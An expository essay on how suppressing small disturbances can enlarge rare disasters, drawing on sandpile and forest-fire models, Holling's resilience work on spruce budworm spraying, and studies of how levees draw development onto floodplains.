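In *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, Cajueiro and Andrade (2010) tried deliberately triggering small avalanches on a sloping grid. Each site can hold one unit of sand, and a second unit makes it topple onto two sites downhill. The controller manages one region and uses a copy of it to test what would happen if a unit landed on each site. If the avalanche would reach a set size, such as 4 sites, the controller moves the unit already on that site in the real grid downhill before another lands on it.

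Large avalanches became much rarer, so the gain did not come merely from adding small ones to the average. With a threshold of 4 sites, the controller intervened about once every three steps. Raising the threshold to 8 reduced this to about once every eight steps but prevented fewer large avalanches.

The controller's information was essential. Cajueiro and Andrade also tried a version that set off full sites at random, just as often as the targeted version scanned the region. It reduced large avalanches only slightly, because only a few of the sites it set off were dangerous. Allowing small failures indiscriminately may therefore achieve little, and few people who run real systems have an up-to-date copy of the system on which to test every site.

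### Highly optimized tolerance

Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed a rival explanation for heavy tails, which they called highly optimized tolerance. A planner with limited resources uses most of them to guard against common events, which leaves the system vulnerable to rare ones even if no stock has built up.

Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, use the simplest version, the probability-loss-resource model. Fires of type *i* occur with probability *q*ᵢ, and the planner gives them resources *r*ᵢ, which one can picture as firebreaks. The area lost is

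*l*ᵢ = (*c*/2)(1/*r*ᵢ² − 1),

where *c* is a constant. The square appears because fires cover areas, while people stop them along lines. If firebreaks divide the land into squares, doubling the number of breaks in each direction cuts each square to a quarter of its area. The planner has a fixed total of resources and divides it so as to minimise the expected loss, which is the sum of *q*ᵢ*l*ᵢ.

When the expected burned area is at its minimum, an extra unit of resources reduces it by the same amount whichever type of fire it is spent on, so *r*ᵢ is proportional to the cube root of *q*ᵢ. A type of fire that is 1,000 times rarer than another therefore gets a tenth of the resources and burns about 100 times the area when it occurs. With many types of fire, the chance of a fire at least as large as *l* falls roughly as *l* to the power −0.5, until fires approach the largest possible size.

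Moving resources from common fires to rare ones would increase the average area burned, so the planner's allocation would be a mistake only if damage grew more than proportionally with area, as in the sandpile. If damage grew as the square of the area, for example, the rare fire should get about a quarter of the common fire's resources instead of a tenth, and would burn about 16 times the area instead of 100 times.

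The two explanations lead to different advice. If fuel is building up, letting small fires burn will shrink the large ones. In the probability-loss-resource model, it will do so only if the planner also uses the resources saved to protect against rare fires.

Moritz and colleagues compared the predicted curve with several sets of fire records, including 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land and 120 of the largest western fires between 1150 and 1960, dated from tree rings. An exponent of about 0.5 fitted all the sets well, whereas the forest-fire model gives about 0.15. Raising the size threshold tenfold makes fires at least that large about three times rarer with an exponent of 0.5, but only 1.4 times rarer with 0.15. The forest-fire model therefore produces far too many large fires compared with small ones.

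That is good evidence against the forest-fire model as a description of real fire sizes, but weaker evidence that forests are optimized. Moritz and colleagues also ran a detailed simulation of the Santa Monica Mountains, with realistic winds, slopes and regrowth but no planner. It reproduced the fire sizes recorded in a nearby national forest almost exactly. They accept that the match does not prove their explanation, and that it isn't obvious what "resources" would mean in a landscape nobody manages.

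The firefighting model of Hulsey and colleagues contains no optimization, yet it also gives an exponent near 0.5 when there are no crews and spread and burning out are in balance. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman reports the conventional view that many different mechanisms produce power laws. The shape of the tail can rule out some models but can't identify the right one.

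### What happens when the assumptions fail

The balance equation is simple bookkeeping, so it is hard to dispute within the model, but real systems can violate its assumptions.

The inflow of new stock may stop. In the forest-fire model, trees grow only on empty sites, which are always plentiful with *ρ* near 0.4. *Understanding Shifts in Wildfire Regimes as Emergent Threshold Phenomena* (Zinck, Pascual and Grimm, 2011) changed one rule, so that a burning site might go out before it lit its neighbours. The paper defines spread success as the rate of lighting divided by the rate of going out. When spread success is below 1, trees cover nearly the whole grid, leaving little room for new ones, yet fires stay small.

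The balance still holds in that case, because a nearly full forest has almost no room to grow. At *ρ* = 0.99 and *p*/*f* = 1,000, the average fire burns only about 10 trees. When the spread success passes 1, the density drops abruptly to about 0.41 and fires become much larger. A large stock is therefore dangerous only if failures can spread through it. Zinck and colleagues expect firefighting to be effective below the threshold and of limited use above it, where fires stop mainly because they run out of fuel or the weather changes.

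The stock may also have another way out. Dead wood rots, and loggers remove trees. If these take away half of what grows, fires have only the other half to burn. Rot also tends to increase as dead wood piles up, so a forest could in principle reach a balance with hardly any fire. Gang and colleagues tested a second outlet in a sandpile of 20 by 20 sites by emptying every full site at regular intervals. This made large events much rarer when they did it often, but it had no clear effect when they did it only once every 800 grains or less. (They intended the emptying to represent prescribed burning, though the state fire records they examined gave only weak support for it.)

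Finally, the equation describes a system that has settled into a balance, and many real systems haven't. Parks and colleagues found that their sites burned at 23% of the old rate over 39 years. A forest in the model could not keep burning that little if growth and *ρ* stayed roughly the same, because the unburned trees would soon feed larger fires. Either western forests are still far from a balance, or part of the growth is going somewhere other than into fires, and probably both are true. The equation doesn't specify a date by which the missing fires must occur. Events can also be larger before a system settles than afterward. Grassberger discarded at least the first million lightning strikes in each simulation because excessively large fires occur before the model settles.

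### Doubts about criticality

The forest-fire model became famous as an example of self-organized criticality, but it may not be a good one. If it were critical in the usual sense, its fire sizes would follow a single power law over an ever wider range as lightning became rarer. Grassberger tested this on grids of up to 65,536 by 65,536 sites, with *p*/*f* as high as 256,000. The power laws others had reported seemed to be temporary features of smaller simulations. He conjectured that *ρ* eventually climbs to about 0.59, the density at which a randomly planted forest first connects from one side to the other, but he roughly estimated that *p*/*f* would have to reach about 10⁴⁰ first.

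Schenk and colleagues attribute the irregular shape to the patchiness of the forest. Lightning in a sparse patch burns a small, ragged cluster, while lightning in a dense patch burns nearly all of it. Combining the two kinds of fire gives a size distribution that looks like a power law but isn't one. Palmieri and Jensen (2017), in *The Forest Fire Model Revisited*, are more favourable to the model. They found that its density fluctuates around a typical value instead of settling on a critical one, and they argue that this may make it a better guide to real systems, since rainfall and brain activity seem to fluctuate similarly.

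These doubts don't affect the balance equation, which requires only a steady state. Even in a forest with no critical point, fewer ignitions would mean larger fires on average. The doubts do matter to anyone using the model to predict how large the largest fires will be.

A power law seems to be a poor guide to the largest real fires, which are eventually stopped by a coast, a desert or a change in the weather. *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026) reports that power laws and lognormal distributions, which have somewhat lighter tails, both described most Australian bushfires well across four orders of magnitude but overestimated the probability of extremely large ones.

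Zinck and colleagues went further and argued that real forests do not organize themselves into a critical state. If they did, the distribution of fire sizes should be much the same everywhere, because forests would return to that state after any disturbance. Among recorded Canadian fires larger than 199 hectares from 1959 to 1999, the distribution varied widely between regions. Estimated spread success ranged from 0.72 on the Pacific coast to well above 1 in the far north. In the Boreal Plains it rose from about 0.96 before 1980 to about 1.00 afterwards, and the average recorded fire grew from 3,278 to 9,066 hectares. A small change in how easily fire spreads, perhaps due to climate or vegetation, could account for that increase without any change in suppression.

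## Stability and resilience in managed ecosystems

In the fire model of Zinck and colleagues, a slight increase in how easily fire spreads can shift a forest abruptly from small fires to large ones. Since the 1970s, some ecologists have argued that managers can cause abrupt shifts by keeping an ecosystem too steady. The argument depends on distinguishing two measures of stability, because a system can do well on one while getting worse on the other.

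### Two kinds of resilience

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished stability, which is how quickly and smoothly a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance, from resilience, which is how much change it can absorb and still persist. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave these two concepts the names most people now use. Engineering resilience is how well a system resists a disturbance near its usual state and how fast it returns. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance it can take before it shifts to a different state controlled by different processes.

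The standard picture is a ball in a valley. If the ground near the bottom is steep, the ball rolls back quickly after a small push, so engineering resilience is high. Ecological resilience depends on how far away the ridge is, because a ball that crosses it rolls into the next valley and stays there. If the ridge moves closer to the ball while the bottom of the valley keeps its shape, the ball still recovers from small pushes as fast as before, and anyone who watches only those recoveries will think nothing has changed. But a medium-sized push that the ball would once have rolled back from now sends it over the ridge.

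A system can also fluctuate widely and still be very resilient. Holling's example was the forest of eastern Canada, where the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats conifer needles, had broken out six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. An outbreak kills mostly fir, which lets spruce and birch recover, so the mixture of trees persists because the budworm population is unstable.

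### The budworm model

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, described the budworm with one equation:

d*B*/d*t* = *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*) − *βB*²/(*α*² + *B*²)

Here *B* is the number of larvae per acre. The first term is logistic growth, in which the population grows at rate *r* when it is small and stops growing at *K*, the most larvae the foliage can feed. The second term is the number of larvae that predators, mainly birds, eat. Birds mostly ignore a rare insect, learn to look for it as it becomes common, and eventually can't eat any more, so their catch levels off at *β*. Their catch is half of *β* when *B* equals *α*.

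The population can therefore settle at a low density, where birds limit the insects' numbers, or at a high density, where only the food supply does. Between the two is a threshold above which the insects multiply faster than birds can eat them.

As the forest grows, *K* and *α* rise in proportion to its branches, because there is more to eat and more for the birds to search. The birds' maximum catch stays the same, so it is spread over more and more branches. Ludwig and colleagues' best estimates of the parameters give these results, with densities in larvae per branch:

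| Branch area, as a share of a mature forest's | Low density | Threshold | High density | Time for half of a small disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 5.4 | about 330 | 6 months |
| 40% | 0.5 | 2.3 | about 330 | 9 months |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.3 | about 330 | over 3 years |
| 60% | none | none | about 330 | – |

Between 20% and 40%, the distance from the low density to the threshold shrinks by two-thirds, from 5.2 larvae per branch to 1.7. Recovery from a small disturbance takes only three months longer, which would be hard to notice in insect counts. The slowdown becomes obvious only when the forest is on the verge of an outbreak.

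Just past 50%, the low density and the threshold meet and disappear, and the insects increase until they run short of food. No outside trigger is necessary. (In his 1973 account, Holling thought that an outbreak also required a run of unusually dry years. In the model, dry years could push the insects over the threshold early.)

The jump is also hard to reverse, because birds regain control of the insects only when the branch area has fallen to about 1% of a mature forest's. The trees can survive about four years of defoliation. Then the old firs die, young ones replace them, and the next outbreak comes roughly 40 years after the last.

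### What spraying did

From the early 1950s, planes sprayed the forests of New Brunswick with insecticide. In Ludwig and colleagues' model, trees can survive indefinitely if they produce energy as fast as the insects drain it, which they can do with up to about 118 larvae per branch. Spraying that keeps the insects below this level saves the trees, even though the insects may still be 100 times as common as when birds controlled them. They identify this state with the "perpetual outbreak" observed in New Brunswick.

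The equations also show why spraying is hard to stop. A forest in balance with sprayed insects keeps at least half of a mature forest's branch area, which is about the level at which birds can no longer control the insects. If the spraying ends, the insects increase again towards 330 per branch and the trees die. Spraying preserves the foliage that the insects eat, much as preventing fires preserves fuel.

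According to Holling, spraying saved the pulp and paper industry in the short term, and companies responded by building more mills. In the early 1970s he concluded that the forest was vulnerable to an outbreak that would kill more trees, over a larger area, than any before it.

The main crisis came in the late 1970s, when a forest inventory showed that there would not be enough wood for the existing mills. Companies had cut a lot of timber, and years of moderate insect damage had weakened mature stands. Spraying had also become more expensive as oil prices rose. A new law then changed how the province licensed and managed its forests.

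This is good evidence that people came to depend on spraying, but much weaker evidence that spraying made outbreaks larger. *A model of an Outbreak*, a set of lecture notes, puts the area defoliated at 10 million hectares in the outbreak of 1910, 25 million in 1940 and 55 million in 1970. The area had already more than doubled before spraying began, so the later increase may not be due to spraying. The notes also call the biology behind this kind of model "not very solid", because it leaves out important factors such as disease.

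### The argument against command and control

Holling and Meffe turned cases like this one into a general argument about what they called command-and-control management. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, found that people had stated the theory loosely and inconsistently, and set out its steps by combining their paper with two other works. The part that comes from Holling and Meffe goes roughly like this:

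1. An agency picks one variable, such as insect numbers or the annual catch, and holds it steady. This narrows the natural variation in the ecosystem.
2. The variation had been maintaining other parts of the ecosystem. They now change, slowly, and the agency isn't measuring them.
3. Early success leads the agency to cut research and monitoring, while industries invest as if the control will last.
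4. The ecosystem therefore loses resilience, and a disturbance that it could once absorb causes a crisis. The people who depend on the control respond by demanding more of it.

Holling describes how steady grazing made African grasslands more vulnerable to drought. Wild herds used to graze them intensely and then leave them to recover. Intense grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the pauses favoured grasses that grow faster but need more water. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density, and the fast-growing grasses took over. The land was more productive for a while, but a drought could then turn it into shrubland.

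Salmon hatcheries on the west coast of North America made catches larger and more predictable, so people invested in more fishing. The extra fishing wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks and left the industry relying on a few hatchery stocks. The investment therefore made a collapse more likely, whereas New Brunswick's extra mills mainly made a collapse more expensive.

The weakest premise is probably that holding one variable steady degrades the others. Cox points out that it can help preserve them instead. US conservation law often protects a single species in the hope that keeping its habitat intact will support everything else that lives there. Whether control is harmful seems to depend on what the chosen variable needs to stay steady. A stable population of a rare owl may require an old forest, but a plantation can supply a constant timber harvest.

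### Cutting short-term variance

Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) tested a narrower claim in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*. They used three established models with thresholds to simulate managers who smoothed out fluctuations over a few years.

- **A lake.** In a model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, the water stays clear while less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters each year, and turns permanently murky with algae above 1.84. The manager runs a sewage plant and makes small, brief changes to its discharge to offset recent shocks. Water quality varied less over periods shorter than about six years and more over longer ones. The lake left its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it did without the smoothing.
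- **A fishery.** The manager adjusts the total catch to keep it steady from year to year. The fish population collapsed at a lower harvest rate, partly because smoothing also raised the average catch slightly. In a second version, the manager smoothed environmental shocks and left the harvest rule alone, and the population still collapsed sooner.
- **A rangeland.** The manager controls woody plants, for example by cutting or burning them, to keep the amount of grass steady. Without this, grass declined gradually as ranchers added cattle. With it, the grass disappeared entirely at a lower number of cattle.

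This happened because the smoothing moved the variation to longer timescales. When good and bad years alternate, each bad year ends before the fish population has fallen far, but a long run of mildly bad years can reduce it to the threshold.

Engineers have an exact version of this result for linear systems. Under Bode's law, the sum of the logarithm of the variance over all frequencies can't change. Suppose a system fluctuates equally at every frequency, and a manager cuts the variance of the faster half of the frequencies to a quarter. If the increase is spread evenly, the variance of the slower half must quadruple, and the overall variance more than doubles. Carpenter and colleagues note that no law this clear exists for nonlinear systems such as lakes.

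Some smoothing was harmless. In the rangeland model, grass stayed plentiful at every number of cattle tested when the manager damped the slow fluctuations and let the fast ones grow. The models therefore give much more reason to worry about managers who try to make each year like the last than about those who try to avoid bad decades.

Carpenter and colleagues also point out that managers lose information when they damp an ecosystem's fluctuations. Fluctuations usually become larger and slower as an ecosystem approaches a threshold, which can serve as a warning, but damping them makes that warning unreliable.

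### Do real ecosystems have these thresholds?

Carpenter and colleagues chose models with thresholds, so we can't use their results to judge how common thresholds are. If a system has only one stable state, no disturbance can move it into another, and engineering resilience is the only kind worth measuring.

Shallow lakes used to be a favourite example of two stable states, one clear and full of plants, the other murky with algae. Davidson, Sayer and Jeppesen, in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States with several co-authors. When they averaged the data over as many as five years, algae simply increased with nutrients, and they found no sign of two separate states. In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), their colleague Graeber draws the practical conclusion that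 adding predatory fish can't keep such a lake clear for long, and that only a lasting cut in nutrients will. Lake Mendota is much deeper than these lakes, so the result doesn't refute the model of it, but it does weaken the best-known analogy. (A more recent review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, still lists shallow lakes as a classic case.)

Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, examined 36 meta-analyses covering over 4,600 measured impacts on natural communities. They rarely detected a threshold, and concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to use thresholds to manage nature. But thresholds may have existed without being detected, because small variations in the responses were enough to hide a real threshold in their own simulations.

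Evidence for thresholds can also mislead. Researchers often infer two stable states from data that cluster around two values. *Reconstructing community dynamics from limited observations* explains how a system with only one stable state can produce the same pattern. If fluctuations are strong near that state and weak elsewhere, the system will sometimes move away from it and linger where fluctuations are weak. This is a reason to be cautious about *Alternative stable states of microbiome structure and soil ecosystem functions* (2025), which inferred several stable states from more than 1,500 samples of farm soil.

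Experiments that start identical systems from different points are more convincing. In *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability* (2024), researchers grew four species of microbes in all six possible pairs, giving one species or the other 99% of the starting cells. In every pair, whichever species started in the majority drove out the other. Some living systems therefore have two stable states, at least in the laboratory.

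Elsewhere the answer may depend on details that managers seldom know. *Herbivore community function shapes resilience and bistability of coral reefs* (2025) models a reef where moderate fishing could leave either much coral or little, depending on how much there was at the start. Once browsers, one of the model's groups of plant-eating fish, made up at least 70% of the plant-eaters, the starting amount no longer mattered, though coral could still collapse abruptly as fishing increased.

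### Measuring resilience before it runs out

Even where a threshold exists, people may not know how close the system is to it. Holling admitted in 1973 that measuring resilience directly would take immense knowledge of the system. USGS's *Ecological resilience* (2016) notes that it is often obvious when a system has exceeded its resilience but difficult to predict when it will.

This makes some historical cases hard to judge. Fishing crews took around six million pounds of lake trout a year from Lake Michigan from 1898 to 1940. Catches rose for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct there. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, had recently arrived through a canal. Holling argued that fishing had already used up the trout's resilience, so something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey hadn't. He may be right, since lampreys were still scarce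 when the trout collapsed. But we would also expect a steady catch followed by a crash if the trout had been fairly safe until a new predator appeared.

### Tight control that lasts

Holling himself raised the best counterexample, which is that birds and mammals have flourished while holding their body temperature within a narrow band, close to the level that would kill them. He compared the ranges of internal temperature that different animals can survive, which were about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals, 30°C for cold-blooded animals in water, and 20°C for birds and mammals. He took this as confirmation that less variation always means less resilience in whatever is being regulated.

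Ecological resilience is a poor measure of danger on its own. A mammal can survive a narrower range of internal temperatures than a lizard, but its temperature also varies much less. Control shrinks both the range of conditions a system can survive and the disturbances it faces, so the risk rises only if the range shrinks faster than the disturbances do.

Holling thought that body temperature stays under control because animals have five ways of regulating it, from sweating to burning more energy. None is especially efficient, but their ranges overlap, so one can take over where another stops working. He saw the same arrangement in the 35 bird species that eat budworm larvae, because different species feed most heavily at different insect densities. In the sprayed forests, much of the budworm control came from insecticide alone.

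## Levees and the growth of what stands behind them

Levees, the embankments that keep a river off its floodplain, can attract houses and factories much as spraying in New Brunswick attracted mills. This development increases the exposure to floods, but holding back a small flood doesn't store up water for a larger one the way a dry forest accumulates fuel.

### White's levee effect

The American geographer Gilbert White described this process in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), and later researchers called it the levee effect. *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, a profile from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, White's team at the University of Chicago found in 1958 that American flood losses were still rising, although the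 country had spent $4 billion on flood protection since 1936. Losses would also rise as the country grew richer and more crowded, so this finding alone doesn't show that protection had backfired.

The levee effect can involve up to three processes:

- More building: people develop the protected land faster than they otherwise would have.
- Less preparation: people who feel safe stop insuring their homes, raising their floors or planning for a flood.
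- Higher water: a river that used to spread across its floodplain has to pass between the levees, so it rises higher there and sometimes in neighbouring towns.

More building exposes more property to a large flood, less preparation can make the damage to each building worse or harder to recover from, and higher water makes the flood itself more severe. Most of the good evidence is about the increase in building, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

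### A model of a town beside a river

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, combined these processes in a simple model. Their imaginary town, WetTown, starts as a village 2 km from a river, with no levee and no experience of floods. Four quantities then change together:

| Quantity | Between floods | When the town floods |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the settlement | grows by up to 2% a year, and faster near the river | shrinks by the damage and the cost of raising the levee |
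| Distance from the river | falls as memory fades | starts to increase if the memory is strong enough |
| Height of the levee | slowly decays | rises, if the town can afford it and the damage exceeds the cost |
| Memory of floods | halves about every 14 years | rises by the share of the town destroyed, or by half that if people raise the levee |

In the model, people move towards the river because trade is better there. A town grows by 1.6% a year at 1 km from the water, by 1.2% at 2 km, and not at all at 5 km. Memory of floods leads people to move back from the river. When memory is set to 0.1, the town moves towards a distance of 1.2 km, and when it is set to 0.2, towards 2.4 km. A town with 100 times the area moves at a tenth of the speed.

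The share of the town that a flood destroys is

*F* = 1 − exp(−(*W* + 0.5*H*)/(0.01*D*)),

where *W* is how far the river would rise above its banks without a levee, *H* is the height of the levee and *D* is the town's distance from the river, all in metres. If *W* + 0.5*H* is no higher than the levee, the town stays dry and *F* is zero.

The 0.5*H* term reflects the model's assumption that a levee raises the river by half the levee's height. Suppose the river rises 3 metres and floods the town, and people respond by building a levee 3.3 metres high, 10% above the flood level. The next time the same amount of water comes down, the river reaches 4.65 metres and spills over the levee. The levee would have to be 6 metres high to hold the water back, because a taller levee also raises the river more.

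With a 6-metre levee, a rise of 2.5 metres does no damage, whereas it would have destroyed 15% of an unprotected town 1,500 metres from the river. A rise of 4 metres gets over the top:

| Share of the town destroyed by a 4-metre rise | 1,500 metres from the river | 1,000 metres from the river |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | 23% | 33% |
| 6-metre levee | 37% | 50% |

If the levee has also drawn people 500 metres closer to the river, flooding destroys half the town instead of just under a quarter. Either the higher water or the move alone would have done less damage.

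Di Baldassarre and colleagues simulated a town through 2,000 years of high water at three levee prices. When levees were too expensive to build, every high water flooded the town, but the damage was moderate and people eventually settled at a fairly stable distance from the river. When levees were cheap, floods were rare and catastrophic. At the middle price, the town could not afford a levee until about year 700, and then it switched from frequent moderate floods to rare disasters.

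Whether the levees were a mistake depended on how fast they wore out. The town with cheap levees grew the least of the three when its levees lost about half their height in 200 years. When they lost only about 5%, it flooded rarely and grew the most. Large floods became worse in both versions, but only the version with short-lived levees gives much support to the claim that protection did more harm than good.

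Di Baldassarre and colleagues call their model an educated hypothesis, and its results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that levees raise high water by 50% of their height. The researchers cite measurements from 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa, where levees had raised high water abruptly and usually by a lot, but these don't establish the 50% figure. If levees raised the river by only 10% of their height, a levee of about 3.4 metres would hold back the 3-metre rise.

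The other assumption is that people learn about floods only by being flooded. In a survey of 400 people in flood-prone areas, 90% did name past floods as the main reason they were aware of the risk, and only 5% mentioned official information. But a government can restrict building or require insurance even if most residents have forgotten the last flood, and the model leaves this out.

Occhiobello, a real town on the Po in Italy, followed a similar path. Its population grew as people raised the levees, until a levee failed in 1951 and the flood sharply interrupted that growth. People then built the levees higher, and the population started growing again.

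### How much growth cancels out a levee

Whether a levee still reduces expected losses depends on how much the exposure behind it grows. Suppose a moderate flood comes once in 10 years on average and costs 5, and an extreme flood comes once in 100 years and costs 30. The expected loss is 5/10 + 30/100, or 0.8 a year. A levee that stops all the moderate floods but none of the extreme ones cuts this to 0.3.

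| | Expected loss per year | Loss in an extreme flood |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | 0.8 | 30 |
| Levee, same exposure | 0.3 | 30 |
| Levee, exposure doubles | 0.6 | 60 |
| Levee, exposure grows 2.67 times | 0.8 | 80 |

Exposure has to grow to about 2.7 times its original level before the yearly loss returns to what it was without the levee. An extreme flood then causes a loss of 80 instead of 30. If exposure only doubles, the yearly loss is still a quarter lower than it was without the levee, but an extreme flood causes twice the damage.

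Growth behind a levee should be compared with how much people would have built without it. If the town would have doubled in size anyway, it has to grow more than fivefold behind the levee to cancel out the levee's benefit.

The threshold is lower if the levee makes each building's losses worse. If higher water and less preparation together add 50% to the damage in an extreme flood, exposure has to grow by a factor of only 1.8. The threshold is also lower if the cost rises more than proportionally with the damage. If the cost rises as damage to the power 1.5, exposure has to grow by a factor of only 1.4.

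There is a 74% chance that no extreme flood occurs over 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, so most people who bought a house when the levee was new would pay off the loan without seeing the levee fail.

### How much people build

The best evidence on how levees affect building compares development after a levee went up with development elsewhere over the same period. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, made this comparison for American housing and found that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50% relative to areas without levee protection. The effect lasted for decades but gradually faded.

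That is a large response, but it would take a long time to cancel out the levee in the example. Suppose the number of houses grows by 3% a year with the levee and would have grown by 2% without it. After 30 years there are about a third more houses than without it. Reaching 2.7 times as many takes about 100 years, and the effect fades well before then. Reaching the lower thresholds of 1.8 and 1.4 times as many takes about 60 and 35 years, respectively.

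So in a typical place, extra housing alone probably doesn't make a levee counterproductive, though it does make the largest floods more costly. This reasoning works less well for land that was nearly empty before the levee. If nobody would have built there otherwise, the levee accounts for almost all of the later exposure, and a 50% average is a poor guide there.

The US Flood Control Act of 1936 led to levees and floodwalls that protected about 5% of the country's land. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) compared neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the protected zones over a longer period, from 1940 onwards. House prices inside the zones rose relative to those outside. Population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others, so the results don't clearly show that more people moved in.

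Their best-known number comes from a simulation comparing a government that can commit to a long-term plan with one that decides afresh each decade. The government with a plan builds levees and then lets them wear out, because it knows that promising to maintain them would attract more people. The other keeps building and maintaining levees, because by then people live on the floodplain and need protection. Its levee system is much larger, and three to four times as many people move there.

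The simulation suggests that people respond to the protection they expect as well as to existing levees. It is weaker evidence about how many people actually moved, because the factor of three to four compares two hypothetical governments, one of which also builds far more levees.

### Do people prepare less?

Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, studied flood insurance around 165 American levees. They compared places that had just got a levee with places that would get one at least four years later, because places that never build levees would make a less fair comparison. Over the next three years, the share of homes with flood insurance fell by 1.6 percentage points from 8%, or about a fifth. The true fall could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large.

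The timing helps to explain the fall. A new levee changes insurance prices and rules only if the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later accredits it, accepting that it can hold back a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Premiums then fall, and many owners no longer have to buy insurance. Vinnakota and Ziff found no clear further drop after accreditation, so people seem to have been responding to the levee itself.

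In the example, the levee cuts expected losses by 63%, so a 20% fall in insurance could be a sensible reaction rather than a sign that people felt too safe. But the levee stops the small floods, such as one that wets the carpet every ten years, which a family could have paid for. It leaves the rare flood that reaches the roof and may ruin them, and insurance is most useful against losses of that kind.

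Insurance is also an imperfect measure of preparation. Dropping it changes who pays for the damage and how quickly people recover, but not how much harm the water does to the house. To say that less preparation makes floods more destructive, we would need to know whether people also stop raising their floors or planning an evacuation.

### Higher water behind the levee and next door

A levee can increase the risk to a house even if nobody builds anything new. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi. Nicholas Pinter and colleagues modelled floods of four sizes there with and without the levees, including cases in which the levees failed. The levees prevented about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming and some low-lying property. But they increased the risk of flood damage for up to a third of the homes and 22% of the commercial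 buildings behind them.

These results are compatible because the levees stop many floods that would have covered fields and the lowest buildings. A house on slightly higher ground gains little, since small floods would rarely have reached it, and the damage can be catastrophic if the levee fails in a large flood. The total loss in the district can therefore fall while some residents are worse off.

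Levees can also harm people outside the district. In the same model, the Sny Island levees raised the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet. Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, compared repeated sales of the same homes and found signs of this harm in house prices. Levees raised the value of protected homes by 3–4% and lowered the value of nearby homes by 1–5% because they shifted flood risk onto those homes. Any estimate that counts only the damage behind a levee therefore overstates its benefits.

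### The narrowing of the Shinano River

In Niigata, a port city on Japan's longest river, flood protection encouraged people to build on land reclaimed from the river. In 1924, engineers finished a channel 60 km upstream of the city that diverted floodwater to the sea. With the risk apparently under control, the prefecture filled in about 200 hectares of the river in the 1930s and 1940s and used the land for schools, hospitals, offices and houses (Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki, 2026, *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability*).

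The river narrowed from 800 metres to 273 in the city, and its estimated capacity fell by about two-thirds, from 4,500 cubic metres per second to 1,530. The reduced capacity was enough for the flood of 1925. The floods of 1978, 2004 and 2011 were larger, carrying between 2,250 and 3,386 cubic metres per second, but by then a second diversion channel, finished in 1972, had largely replaced the lost capacity.

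Ishiwatari and colleagues calculated that, in 2015 prices, the new land was worth 290 billion yen and cost 223 billion to create, an apparent profit of 67 billion. But if the 365 billion yen for the second channel counts as a cost of filling in the river, the project made a loss of 298 billion.

That probably charges too much to the land project. The second channel also keeps silt out of the port, and drainage works on the tributaries had begun to send more floodwater into the city. But the loss doesn't depend on charging the full amount. If filling in the river was responsible for more than about 18% of the second channel's cost, the project lost money. (The figures also depend on how the calculation converts costs from the 1930s into modern money. With a discount rate of 6% instead of 4%, the land project loses money even before the second channel is counted.)

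They also give a much larger loss of about 12 trillion yen, but nearly all of it is flood damage that the second channel prevented. The figure is an estimate of what narrowing the river might have cost if nobody had built the channel.

### Regulation and the weakening of the effect

The levee effect can change over time. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of annual land-use maps. After levees were built, urban growth on the protected floodplains sped up more than it did in the surrounding counties, especially in the central and western United States. The effect later weakened and eventually reversed, which they link to laws and regulations on floodplain development.

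Regulation is a plausible cause, though the timing alone can't establish it. Developers may also have run out of good sites behind the levees, which would fit the fading effect that Georgic and Klaiber found. Later levees may have protected towns that were already full. If regulation is responsible, the comparison with forests has a useful limit, because a law can stop people from building on a floodplain but can't stop trees from growing.

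Floodplain rules can also shift development to land just outside the area they cover. American regulations focus on the 100-year floodplain, the land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, and owners just outside it face far fewer requirements. In a national study described in NC State's *How We Classify Flood Risk*, Georgina Sanchez and colleagues found that 24% of developed land lay within 250 metres of the mapped floodplain by 2019, and projected that about 22% of new development up to 2060 would also go there.

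Sanchez argues that the boundary on FEMA's flood map makes land just beyond it look safe. That may be right, but people have long built near rivers, lakes and coasts, and much of this development might be there without any map. Checking whether building moved when FEMA redrew the boundary would be a stronger test.

### What the case studies can settle

Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and of similar effects from measures such as insurance. They judged that 69.6% gave conclusive evidence of the effect, and 5.4% reported that it was absent or had been reduced.

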